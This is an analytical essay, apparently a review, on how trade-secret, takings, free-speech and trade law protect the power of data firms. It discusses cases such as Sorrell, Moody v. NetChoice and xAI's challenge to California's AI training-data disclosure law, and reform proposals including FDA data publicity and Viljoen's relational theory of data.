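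The Supreme Court may settle the point. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to take the case, and says the ruling means that drug makers can never bring a takings claim over their secrets. This overstates the ruling, since Koh wrote that expectations vary with the secret and with the public interest at stake. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, one of the petition's two questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case.

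Events in Oregon during the lawsuit support Kapczynski better than the rulings do, because they suggest that a takings claim can keep information secret for years even if it loses on appeal. According to PhRMA, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023. When Koh ruled in August 2025, the state had published none of them. A judge had asked whether the lawsuit influenced this, and the state's lawyer said it was possible.

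### Data and code as speech

The First Amendment is a stronger shield, because a government can't cure a violation by paying. The most important case for firms that trade in data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which Kapczynski cites only in a footnote. Pharmacies keep records of which doctors prescribe which drugs. Data companies bought these records and produced reports that drug salespeople used to decide what to say to each doctor. Vermont required the doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the records for marketing or drug makers could use them for that purpose.

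The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. The majority treated creating and passing on information as speech, and objected that Vermont had singled out one use and one group of speakers, since researchers and others could still get the records. Justice Breyer, dissenting, considered the law ordinary economic regulation and warned of a return to *Lochner*. His comparison fits Kapczynski's argument well. But the majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had restricted the records much more widely, as HIPAA does. *Sorrell* therefore threatens narrow privacy laws more than broad ones.

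Other courts have extended the idea to software. Search King sued Google in 2002, alleging that Google had maliciously lowered its ranking. The judge dismissed the case in 2003, reasoning that a ranking is an opinion about a website's importance and can't be proved false. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a magazine publisher who had posted a program for breaking the encryption on DVDs. The appeals court agreed with him that computer code is speech. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help it unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple replied that making it write and sign new code would be "compelled speech". The FBI dropped its request before the court ruled on Apple's objection.

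Kapczynski thinks that treating all code as speech would lead to absurd results. Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that concealed how much they polluted, could raise a constitutional objection to an order to write a patch. The makers of implanted medical devices could object to rules that protect the devices from hackers.

Volkswagen could raise this objection, but it would almost certainly lose. *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it serves a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. The publisher lost under that test, and an order to stop cars from polluting the air should pass it easily. Calling code speech mainly lets companies make the state justify a regulation in court, which takes time and money. The greater danger is that a court will apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest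 and a very close fit between the law and its purpose. Few laws survive it.

Kapczynski would stop the argument earlier, by asking whether the activity counts as speech under the First Amendment. Following the legal scholar Robert Post, she holds that the amendment exists so that people can govern themselves and feel that they do. Lawyers' advice to clients is speech in the everyday sense, but the Constitution does not protect it as it protects public debate. A program that operates antilock brakes has nothing to do with public opinion, so it needs no protection. She admits that search is a closer case, but she finds it implausible that Google is the speaker, because a search engine exists to give users what they are looking for.

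*Google: First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012) makes the fullest argument on the other side. Google commissioned it from the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk, who compare a search engine to a newspaper editor or guidebook author, who also selects and arranges other people's material. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from candidates it had criticised. Volokh and Falk think a state likewise cannot tell Google what to rank first. Software does the sorting, but they argue that engineers wrote it to carry out their own judgments about what users will find useful.

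Google's funding of the paper doesn't refute it, and Kapczynski's point about users doesn't fully answer it, since a guidebook also tries to give readers what they are looking for. Her test also has trouble here, because people search for candidates and wars as well as plumbers, and the order of those results can affect public opinion. The guidebook comparison is weakest where Google ranks results by predicting what each person will click, because then it is hard to identify any view that Google is expressing.

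The Supreme Court drew almost this distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression, much as an editor does, when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, as Facebook does when it demotes certain posts. The majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with algorithms that respond only to how users behave, which leaves room for Kapczynski's view.

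California is now testing how much regulation the First Amendment allows, with a law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit declined to block those restrictions in a suit by the platforms' trade association, reasoning that whether such a feed is expressive depends on facts about each platform. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, and the trial judge denied them early relief in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026). In January 2025, the Supreme Court had also upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but found that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China justified it.

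### xAI and the secrecy of training data

A lawsuit over a California law, AB 2013, raises both the takings and speech arguments. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and when the data was collected. It must also say whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law applies to systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and military uses. It does not require a list of individual works, so an illustrator could learn that a company used images from the public internet but not whether it used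 hers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. It argues that full compliance would take its secrets without compensation and force it to speak, and that the law is too vague. xAI has also joined the Oregon dispute. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) puts its training data beside Coca-Cola's formula as something states could extract under Koh's ruling. The fear that Kapczynski had for laws about algorithms has thus reached a law that asks for much less than an algorithm.

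In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training data law, while xAI's case against it continues. On the takings claim, he found that xAI had not shown it had a trade secret to lose. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI said datasets can give a company an advantage, but did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A better-drafted complaint could fix this, since Bernal accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret and AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets. A separate California AI safety law lets developers redact trade secrets, which reduces the risk of a takings claim but also lets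 the company decide first what the public sees.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Under *Stolfi*, a law that makes a company speak directly to the public usually faces strict scrutiny, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction. xAI replies that commercial speech means proposing a sale, and that a company forced to speak isn't proposing one. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the Institute's brief for the other side, which argues for a more relaxed standard when a law helps accurate product information circulate.

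The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Ten days later the court had not published a decision and the duty to disclose remained in force, Popular AI reported. Other companies have complied, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the research institute LawAI. Their compliance makes it harder to argue that such a summary destroys a developer's business.

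### Trade agreements

The third kind of encasement comes from trade agreements between governments. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in force since 1995, requires members to grant patents for at least twenty years, including on medicines, and to allow copyright in software and in original compilations of data. Kapczynski attributes these terms to lobbying by drug companies, Hollywood and publishers. The agreement also requires members to protect trade secrets, which matters more than the patent and copyright terms to a platform whose records are not covered by either.

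Kapczynski says the TRIPS agreement gives states no general discretion to put public health or security first. She has a point about health, because the permitted exceptions are hard to use, but she is mistaken about security. Article 73 contains a security exception, and a WTO panel partly accepted Saudi Arabia's reliance on it in June 2020.

Google did not exist when the WTO agreement was drafted, but it later lobbied for treaties to protect cross-border data flows. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020 as the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, includes such protections. Article 19.11 bars the three governments from restricting cross-border transfers of data, including personal data, that a company makes for its business. Article 19.12 bars them from requiring a company to store data locally as a condition of doing business there. Another article bars them from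 demanding a program's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of sale, although regulators may still demand these for a specific investigation.

Governments may restrict data flows for a legitimate public policy objective if the measure does not discriminate and goes no further than necessary. This exception, which Kapczynski puts in a footnote, gives a privacy law a real defence. It does not remove her objection, because trade arbitrators would decide what was necessary. But she goes too far when she says that the agreement forbids rules like Canada's on keeping health records in the country. The chapter does not cover information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf, which includes much of Canada's health data.

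Kapczynski also feared that companies would use investment treaties to sue governments over data, as the drug company Eli Lilly had sued Canada over its patent law. Eli Lilly lost that case in 2017, and the USMCA largely ended such suits between American investors and Canada.

Kapczynski's forecast about trade looked weakest in October 2023, when the United States withdrew its support at the WTO for proposals on free data flows, local storage and source code. The United States had done more than any other government to spread such rules, but the Biden administration said it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has also restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries.

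The Trump administration has pursued some of the same aims by threatening tariffs. In June 2025, Canada abandoned a tax on large digital firms two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, although no tribunal had ruled against the tax. In July, Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies could send Indonesians' personal data to the United States. This pressure limits what other democracies can do, as Kapczynski feared, but it depends on the sitting president's policy. The USMCA could also lapse. It provided for a joint review in July 2026, and it will expire in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it.

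## What the essay recommends and how it was received

In her conclusion, Kapczynski asks whether democracies can still build enough public power to govern the firms. She warns that no single law created the firms' power and that there will be "no single law to democratize it". She does not offer a detailed regulatory programme or say which of the rules she criticises a legislature should change first.

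A legislature that accepted Kapczynski's diagnosis could, for example, narrow the definition of a trade secret or make some click-wrap terms unenforceable. She also wants reformers to ask about "data and democracy, not just data and dignity". A law that let passengers delete their trip history from Uber would protect their dignity, but Uber would still set drivers' pay with a formula that neither the drivers nor the city could see or vote on.

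The two aims can conflict, and Kapczynski gives no rule for choosing between them. In 2025, a judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The order weakened Google's hold on the market by letting more companies handle records of people's searches, though with privacy safeguards. Someone who agreed with the whole essay could support or oppose the order.

### Breaking up, regulating or replacing the platforms

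Kapczynski comes closest to offering concrete remedies in her footnotes, where she cites other scholars who study how law creates private power. She does not compare their proposals, which differ a lot.

Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) starts from a conflict of interest. Because Amazon competes with the merchants who sell on its site, it can copy their best-selling products and rank its copies higher. Khan would bar a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it. Among the American precedents is a 1906 law in which Congress forbade railways to carry most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could drive out independent ones. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule against unfair ranking, since a regulator needs to know only what business a firm is in. But customers would lose any benefits of having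 both businesses in one firm, and it is hard to say where a platform ends. A map in Google's search results, for example, could be a separate business or part of the answer.

A committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill along these lines in 2021, but it never became law. The European Union adopted a milder rule in its Digital Markets Act, which lets the largest platforms compete with their business users but bars them from favouring their own products in rankings or using those businesses' private data to compete with them.

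K. Sabeel Rahman, in *The New Utilities* (2018), revives reasoning that American reformers once applied to railways and electricity. He treats a service as infrastructure if it is costly to duplicate, if much other activity depends on it, and if its users are vulnerable to whoever controls it. A government can then require the provider to serve everyone on fair terms, separate the essential service from the provider's other businesses, or offer a basic public version. This approach can leave a dominant firm in place, which makes sense where network effects would soon produce another. But it needs a regulator who can recognise unfair treatment. Railway commissions could check published rates, but unfair treatment is harder to detect in a search engine because two people who type the same words may see different results.

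Kapczynski cites Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) for the idea of public options, publicly run services that people can use instead of private ones. A public search engine would have no profits to protect and could let researchers inspect its rankings. It would also give the government a record of what citizens search for, so it would need strict limits on access by the police and intelligence agencies.

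### What the open-access movement got wrong

Kapczynski holds her own side partly responsible for the firms' power. In the 1990s and 2000s, she and other scholars campaigned against strict patents and copyrights, which they saw as the main obstacle to sharing knowledge. Eben Moglen, a theorist of free software, thought creativity would flow wherever networks connected people. Yochai Benkler later described the movement's most ambitious version, which held that winning political battles over free software could do more for people's independence than winning those over labour law. Kapczynski now finds this "painfully, obviously wrong".

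Her evidence is a series of legal positions that turned out to suit Google. Scholars in the movement opposed property rights in data and defended the immunity of internet platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, brought the first case in which a court treated software as speech, on behalf of an academic who wrote encryption code. It later sided with Google against the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people get some search results about themselves removed. Julie Cohen herself was a lead professor on a brief that made the free-speech argument in *Corley*, the DVD case.

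Kapczynski attributes Google's academic alliances to the movement's demand for openness without a theory of private power or of markets. Google funded some of these allies, but she does not think it simply bought them. In 2010, she had already asked whether an internet without formal barriers was really free if older inequalities persisted there. Her example of what went wrong is Google's Android phones, which run on open-source software that anyone may use and modify. In her view, the "volunteer labor of thousands" therefore helps to power Google's surveillance.

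In *Informational Capitalism*, the computer engineer David Rosenthal (2020) disputes the word "volunteer". Sun Microsystems paid him to work on the X Window System, a graphical display system for Unix computers. He explains that only people in organisations that had signed the Unix licence could work on Unix, and that their organisations paid them in one way or another. He also quotes a report that found paid developers did well over 85 per cent of the work on the kernel of Linux, the system at the core of Android. The share from unpaid developers had fallen to 8.2 per cent, from 14.6 per cent in the report's 2012 edition. Rosenthal agrees that early advocates exaggerated what openness could do. But he gives them much of the credit for preventing a world in which each technology giant had its own closed operating system and network protocols, which he thinks Kapczynski would dislike even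 more.

Rosenthal is right about who did the work, but this does little to weaken Kapczynski's argument. If companies pay for open software because it serves their interests, openness is compatible with their power, as she says. His point about closed systems is stronger, because she never considers what would have happened without the movement. Her case that the movement helped the platforms is also weak. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, before much of this scholarship existed, and she does not show that judges or legislators listened to professors more than to lobbyists.

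Rosenthal adds two pieces of legal history to the essay's account. He traces the habit of sharing code partly to antitrust enforcement against AT&T, where Unix began. A 1956 settlement had largely confined the company to the telephone business, so it could not sell Unix as an ordinary product. That restriction was an early version of the separation Khan wants. He also points to California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements, which lets engineers take their skills to a rival. Silicon Valley therefore grew partly because the law weakened companies' control over knowledge, while most of the rules on Kapczynski's list strengthened it.

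### From open data to "data publicity"

Kapczynski still wants the public to have access to information, but her later work sets conditions on who gets it and for what purpose. She calls this "data publicity" to distinguish it from releasing everything.

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), Christopher Morten and Kapczynski apply the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must submit trial results to the FDA before it can sell a new drug in the United States, so the agency holds the world's largest known collection of clinical data. It releases very little of this data to researchers. Merck earned $2 billion a year from the painkiller Vioxx until it withdrew the drug for causing heart attacks and strokes. Later research found signs of the danger in data the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years. By one estimate, the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious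 cardiac events. In 2005, by contrast, independent reviewers noticed a heart risk in the diabetes drug muraglitazar that the agency and its advisory committee had missed, and they helped prevent the drug's approval.

Morten and Kapczynski want the FDA to publish its safety and efficacy data without waiting for requests, ideally when it approves a drug. Researchers would have to sign agreements that protect patients' privacy and limit commercial use before seeing the most sensitive data. Health researchers would have priority over companies. The agency would have to revise its regulations, but Morten and Kapczynski argue that it needs no new statute and would not owe the companies compensation.

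Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada*, found that the European and Canadian regulators already routinely publish such clinical data. The FDA has since decided to disclose its "complete response letters", which explain to a company why it has not approved a drug. The letters are useful, but they do not contain the full trial data that Morten and Kapczynski want. In *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), the Center for Science in the Public Interest urges the agency to go further and publicly acknowledge which applications it is reviewing.

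They suggest that regulators of other complex products, including AI, could learn from the model. They also warn that open data helps only where independent experts have the money and skill to analyse it, as decades of public funding have made possible in medicine. A regulator of search engines or AI models would also first have to obtain the data. The FDA already has it because drug companies must submit it before they can sell a drug, but no American agency has to approve a search engine or an AI model before release.

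Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, argues that legislatures have more power to demand disclosure than they think. She gives examples of how far companies have stretched the idea of a trade secret. Google claimed that the water and energy use of a planned data centre in North Carolina was a trade secret. Lyft made the same claim about the zip codes where it picked up and dropped off passengers, data that could have shown whether it was neglecting some neighbourhoods.

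She revives two early twentieth-century Supreme Court decisions to counter these claims. In *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), the court let Kansas require a syrup maker to state the syrup's ingredients on the label. In *National Fertilizer Association v. Bradley* (1937), it upheld a similar South Carolina law for fertiliser. She derives from them a general rule that a state may make disclosure a condition of sale whenever the information helps to show what the product is. The state would not have to prove a danger to health or weigh the company's loss. She thinks the rule would let states demand the algorithms behind social media feeds.

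The article also revises the essay's account of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Kapczynski now argues that courts and officials commonly misread the decision, and that the Takings Clause applies only if the government has promised to keep a secret. Judge Koh's reasoning in the 2025 Oregon drug-price case came close to this view. If Kapczynski is right, part of the obstacle is that officials give in too early. For example, Nevada adopted rules protecting trade secrets under its law on insulin prices, and the drug industry then dropped its lawsuit.

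Her rule works less well for algorithms than for syrup, because a syrup label lists the ingredients without revealing how to make the product, while a feed's algorithm is much closer to the recipe. A court could accept the old cases and still decide that a summary of how the feed works is enough to inform users about the product. Companies could also still argue that the state is compelling them to speak.

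### Disagreements about the next step

Kapczynski developed the wider agenda with other scholars in the Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy* series, which grew out of a conference in October 2020. In her introduction, from November 2021, she warns that more data can make a democracy less equal. Bertrall Ross and Douglas Spencer found that where American political parties had more detailed data on voters, they invested less in mobilising people on low incomes, probably because such people vote less often and looked like a poor investment.

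The contributors agree that individual consent cannot control data systems, but disagree on what should replace it. Pasquale favours licences for some algorithmic tools and bans on the most dangerous technologies, while Cohen looks to the audits and stress tests that regulators use on banks. Aziz Huq and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar are wary of relying on any one agency and see a role for organised individuals, such as the Google employees who protested against their company's decisions. Mathias Vermeulen's proposal that platforms should have to share data with trusted researchers has become law in the European Union, where detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

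The introduction also contains Kapczynski's fullest remarks on AI in these works. She wrote that machine-learning systems were not "intelligent" in any real sense and that people were too impressed by them. One system for predicting the severity of Covid had learned to rely on the font on scans, because hospitals with sicker patients used that font. Her general judgement of the technology has aged badly, but her concern about secrecy does not depend on that judgement. People cannot easily challenge a decision about credit or bail if they cannot find out how a system reached it, and a more capable system may be harder to question.

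In her interview with The Syllabus (probably from 2023, since she calls price rises for Moderna's Covid vaccine very recent), Kapczynski discusses "democratic market design", which means treating the rules of a market as a public choice. For instance, governments let drug companies set prices, and so share responsibility when prices rise. She also supports public production, including California's plan to make insulin. The state began selling insulin pens under its own label in January 2026, though a private manufacturer makes them. She finds such projects more exciting than the open-access movement of the 2000s because they address the need for public power and don't depend on voluntary sharing.

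One of Kapczynski's interviewers, Evgeny Morozov, called her programme radical in outlook but conservative in its institutions, since Britain's welfare state had gone as far in the 1940s. He thinks the proper alternative to the market is culture rather than the state, and by culture he means the knowledge and practices of communities. But he did not explain how communities would stop a firm like Google from absorbing what they shared, which had been Kapczynski's worry about open access.

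### Viljoen on why consent is not enough

Kapczynski had called data a "social relation" without saying much about which people it relates. Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) works this out in detail. Both scholars build on Cohen's idea of de facto property in data. Viljoen thanks Kapczynski for comments but had presented an early version of her paper in 2018, so she did not simply borrow the idea from the essay.

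Viljoen mainly adds an account of how one person's data affects others. Suppose some drivers let an insurer track them for a discount, and the insurer learns that people who drive home after midnight have more accidents. It can then charge every night-shift worker more, including those who refused the tracker. Viljoen calls the link between people who share such a feature a horizontal relation, and the link between a user and a company a vertical one. Privacy law deals mainly with the vertical relation, because it focuses on whether each person agreed to have their own data collected.

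Viljoen uses this to criticise two kinds of reform. One would treat data as something people can sell. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, for example, proposed in *Radical Markets* (2018) that companies pay people for their data as a form of labour. The other would give people stronger personal rights over their data, as Zuboff wants. Neither reform gives the night-shift worker who refused the tracker any say over what the insurer learns from others. Viljoen concludes that public institutions must decide which data collection is worthwhile, on behalf of everyone it affects. She can therefore also defend some collection that a privacy advocate might oppose, such as a public body's use of household water records to manage a shortage.

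Her theory defines "data and democracy" more precisely than Kapczynski did. The case for individual rights is still strong in one respect, because a majority may vote to collect data that a minority has good reason to withhold. For example, an undocumented immigrant has little protection against a popular decision to track people's movements unless the law also lets individuals refuse.

Angelina Fisher and Thomas Streinz, in *Confronting Data Inequality* (2022), emphasize infrastructure more. They argue that inequality includes unequal power to decide what becomes data, and that whoever controls the devices, software and servers has this power. A city that wins access to Uber's trip records, for example, gets only what Uber chose to record. Fisher and Streinz therefore suggest that governments regain control over some infrastructure as well as demand access to data. This is consistent with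 Kapczynski's objection to comparing data with oil.

### Whether law explains so much

A more basic objection is that law may have done less to create these firms than Kapczynski believes. Jeremy Kessler, a Columbia law professor, makes a version of this objection in *Law and Historical Materialism* (2025), which criticizes the law and political economy movement as a whole rather than this essay. He defends the Marxist view that the way a society produces things explains much of its law. On that view, courts accepted click-wrap contracts because networked business needed them, and a different ruling would not have held the platforms back for long.

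Europe's experience gives this objection some support. The European Union has given database makers a property-like right since the 1990s and has much stricter privacy law than the United States, yet Europeans depend on Google about as heavily as Americans do. The technology seems to have led to similar dominance in both places despite the different laws.

Law may help explain why Google is an American company. Anupam Chander, whom Kapczynski cites, argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American lawmakers in the 1990s deliberately protected internet businesses from liability and kept privacy rules light, while governments in Europe and Asia exposed their start-ups to greater legal risk. His comparison cannot separate the effect of law from other American advantages, such as plentiful venture capital. But it suggests that even if the technology made large platforms likely, legal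 choices affected which companies built them and who received the profits.
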